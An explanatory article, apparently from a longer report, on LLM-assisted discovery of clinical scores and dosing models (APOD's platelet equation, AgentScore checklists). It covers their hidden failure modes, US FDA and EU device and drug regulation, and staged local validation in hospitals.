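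The choice of language model made a bigger difference. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 96%, while three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers reached only 16% to 40%. APOD sends only summary statistics to the language model, which makes it easier for a hospital to accept an outside model.

The most clinically relevant test involved radioligand therapy, in which a radioactive drug attaches to tumour cells. It can also damage bone marrow and lower the number of platelets, which help blood to clot. Using data from 44 patients, APOD chose a structure that researchers had developed for chemotherapy. Its main equation describes the pool $P$ of dividing cells that will become platelets:

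$$\frac{dP}{dt} = k\,P\left(\frac{B_0}{B}\right)^{\gamma}(1 - sA) - k\,P.$$

$B$ is the current platelet count, $B_0$ is its normal level and $A$ is the remaining amount of drug. When the count falls below normal, $B_0/B$ rises above 1 and production speeds up. The drug reduces production by a fraction $sA$.

Ferrara and colleagues then tried the model on 19 later patients at the same hospital, using a median of three platelet counts from each patient's first treatment cycle. The model flagged 11 of the 12 patients whose count later fell below the normal range, and did not flag 5 of the other 7. For one high-risk patient, it predicted that halving the dose from the second cycle would cut the probability of a low count from 94% to 59%.

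The forecasts are promising, but the researchers never compared the dose predictions with observations. The equation assumes that half the drug has half the effect, because $sA$ is proportional to the dose. If nearly all the patients received the standard dose, the equation could fit the data well even if that assumption is false. The printed equations also make the drug fade at the same rate $k$ at which platelet cells mature, for no obvious biological reason.

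Similar tools are spreading to other settings. Murphy applied the Model Discovery Agent to blood glucose, where the data don't include every quantity in the model. *LLM-Guided ODE Discovery and Parameter Inference from Small-Cohort Aggregate Data* (2026) describes AgentODE, which uses only summary statistics from a small group. According to the paper, predictive performance isn't enough to judge a model built this way when clinical data are sparse and noisy.

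### Failures that overall accuracy can hide

Suppose a hospital requires a score to catch at least 80% of deaths. In testing, it catches 756 of 900 deaths in a large group of patients and 45 of 100 in a smaller group. The overall rate is 80.1%, so the score passes, but it misses more than half the deaths in the smaller group.

This could easily happen with a checklist like AgentScore's for kidney injury, which gives a point for creatinine in the top quarter of all patients. Women tend to have less muscle than men and so lower creatinine for the same kidney function. A single cutoff will give the point to fewer women than men with equally damaged kidneys. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues acknowledge that AgentScore has no fairness constraint and recommend checking subgroups before use. APOD has a related gap because it ignores characteristics such as age or genetics that might explain why patients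 respond differently.

AgentScore's data test also works against rare warning signs. For a yes-or-no rule,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}}{2},$$

and AgentScore requires at least 0.60. Suppose a sign appears in 10% of patients who die and 1% of those who survive. Its AUROC is $(0.10 + 0.99)/2 = 0.545$, so the software discards it, even though it is ten times as common among the patients who die. A clinician who asks for the checklist to include rare but dangerous signs won't get this one.

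A score can also depend on information that isn't available at the bedside. If a measurement is missing, AgentScore's checklist treats any rule that uses it as unmet. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues call this conservative, but it makes a patient who hasn't had a blood test look safer.

The kidney-injury task allowed measurements taken up to 245 hours after admission, and doctors diagnose acute kidney injury partly from a rise in creatinine. A checklist that awards a point for high creatinine may therefore be detecting injuries that have already happened. A user who asked for a score to use on arrival should test it with only the measurements available at that point.

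A clinician's mistaken belief is harder to catch. AgentScore's software will reject the resulting rule if it contradicts the data, but past treatment may have followed the same belief. For example, doctors at a hospital might think patients over 80 gain nothing from intensive care, and so rarely admit them. Those patients would then die more often, partly for lack of that care. A tool asked for a score to identify patients who won't benefit would find that age over 80 predicts death, and the clinician would take this as confirmation. More data from the same hospital wouldn't help, because the records can't show what would have happened with treatment. Correcting the belief would take evidence from a trial or from a hospital with a different policy.

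### What US and EU rules cover

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is its guidance on programs that advise health professionals. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the version of 29 January, lists four conditions that a program must meet to escape regulation as a device:

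1. It doesn't process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms and individual test results.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The guidance is not binding, but the conditions come from a statute. They apply to what a program does for patients, so they normally cover the finished score or model and not the tool that discovered it. They also apply only to software, so they do not cover a checklist that doctors add up from a printed card.

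An app that runs the heart-failure checklist might qualify for the exemption, since it uses ordinary test results and its six rules are easy to read. But to meet condition 4, according to the law firm Frier Levitt, the software or its labelling should also state the intended use, intended patients and inputs, and explain in plain language how the developer built and validated it. A developer who kept no record of the search would struggle to write that explanation.

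Other outputs would probably count as devices. In its examples, the FDA treats software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours as a device, but it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a similar program that predicts longer-term risk. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency now considers urgency under condition 4, so AgentScore's checklist for patients who will soon need drugs to raise their blood pressure is likely to be a device. The same is true of any glucose model that reads a continuous monitor, because the FDA counts those readings as a pattern. The platelet model uses separate blood tests, but it would probably still be a device because few doctors could independently review a system with seven hidden quantities.

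US rules for medical devices come closer to requiring faithfulness than any rules in banking. Manufacturers of most software devices must write down design requirements and verify that the finished design meets them. If those requirements include "risk must not fall as creatinine rises", the manufacturer has to test it. But when a requirement appears only in a prompt, the manufacturer may not think to add it to the design requirements.

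The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the four-part exemption. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally at least a class IIa device, and an outside body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A hospital that builds software for its own patients can meet lighter requirements under certain conditions. These rules also apply to the finished product. The EU AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need outside assessment, and these take effect later than its duties for credit models. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the device classes and to how the AI Act applies to devices, so developers need to check the current text.

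Drug applications are the clearest case in which regulators examine the tool as well as its output. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI that only helps find new drugs. Under the guidance, the company defines the question and the model's exact role, then assesses the risk based on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A company that used APOD to justify a dose would probably have to defend both the equations and the way APOD chose them. The European Medicines Agency's 2024 paper on AI takes a similar risk-based approach and holds the applicant responsible.

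US policy may still change. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reports that the FDA's drug centre plans to publish guidance on AI, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain. The FDA has also asked for comments on judging devices that use generative AI by their competency, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. That idea may not affect a checklist written by a language model if the checklist doctors use contains no AI.

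### Testing in stages

A hospital can limit the harm from a bad model by introducing it gradually. The first stage is silent testing, in which software calculates the score for current patients but doctors don't see it. This shows how often inputs are missing when the score is due. When Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues randomly removed a quarter of the measurements, AgentScore's AUROC for deaths in intensive care fell from 0.74 to 0.69. Real gaps aren't random, so the effect in a hospital could be larger or smaller. Silent testing can't show whether a different dose would have helped, because nobody acts on the prediction, so the platelet model's dosing advice would need a clinical trial.

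Clinicians should review the rules before the score influences care. For each input, they could check how the score changes as the patient gets worse, which would expose the problem with the creatinine range in minutes. They should also know which beliefs the user put into the instruction, so that they don't mistake those beliefs for findings.

Local validation matters even if the score works well elsewhere. In the cystic fibrosis data, 4.9% of the UK cases and 32.0% of the Canadian cases had the outcome. Imagine a checklist with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80% in both countries. The share of high-risk labels that prove correct would be

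$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.049}{0.60 \times 0.049 + 0.20 \times 0.951} \approx 13\%$$

at the UK rate, and about 59% at the Canadian rate. The same label would mean very different things to the two sets of doctors.

Once the score is in use, doctors can check every case at first and fewer later. Utah is trying this with an AI system that prescribes acne treatments, though it is not a discovery tool. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

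The number of cases gives a rough idea of what such a review can establish. If doctors find no errors in $n$ cases, the highest reasonably plausible error rate $p$ satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For 100 cases, $p$ is about 3%, and for 500 it is about 0.6%. But if a subgroup makes up 5% of patients, the first 100 cases include only about five from that subgroup, and five cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 45%. A hospital that loosens review should therefore count cases separately for each group of concern.

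As in finance, monitoring has to continue after that, but it gets harder once doctors act on the score. If they treat high-risk patients early and save them, the score's warnings will look like false alarms, and refitting it to the new records could make it rate similar patients as safe. The hospital should therefore record how doctors responded to each score and, like a bank, repeat the original tests after any refit.
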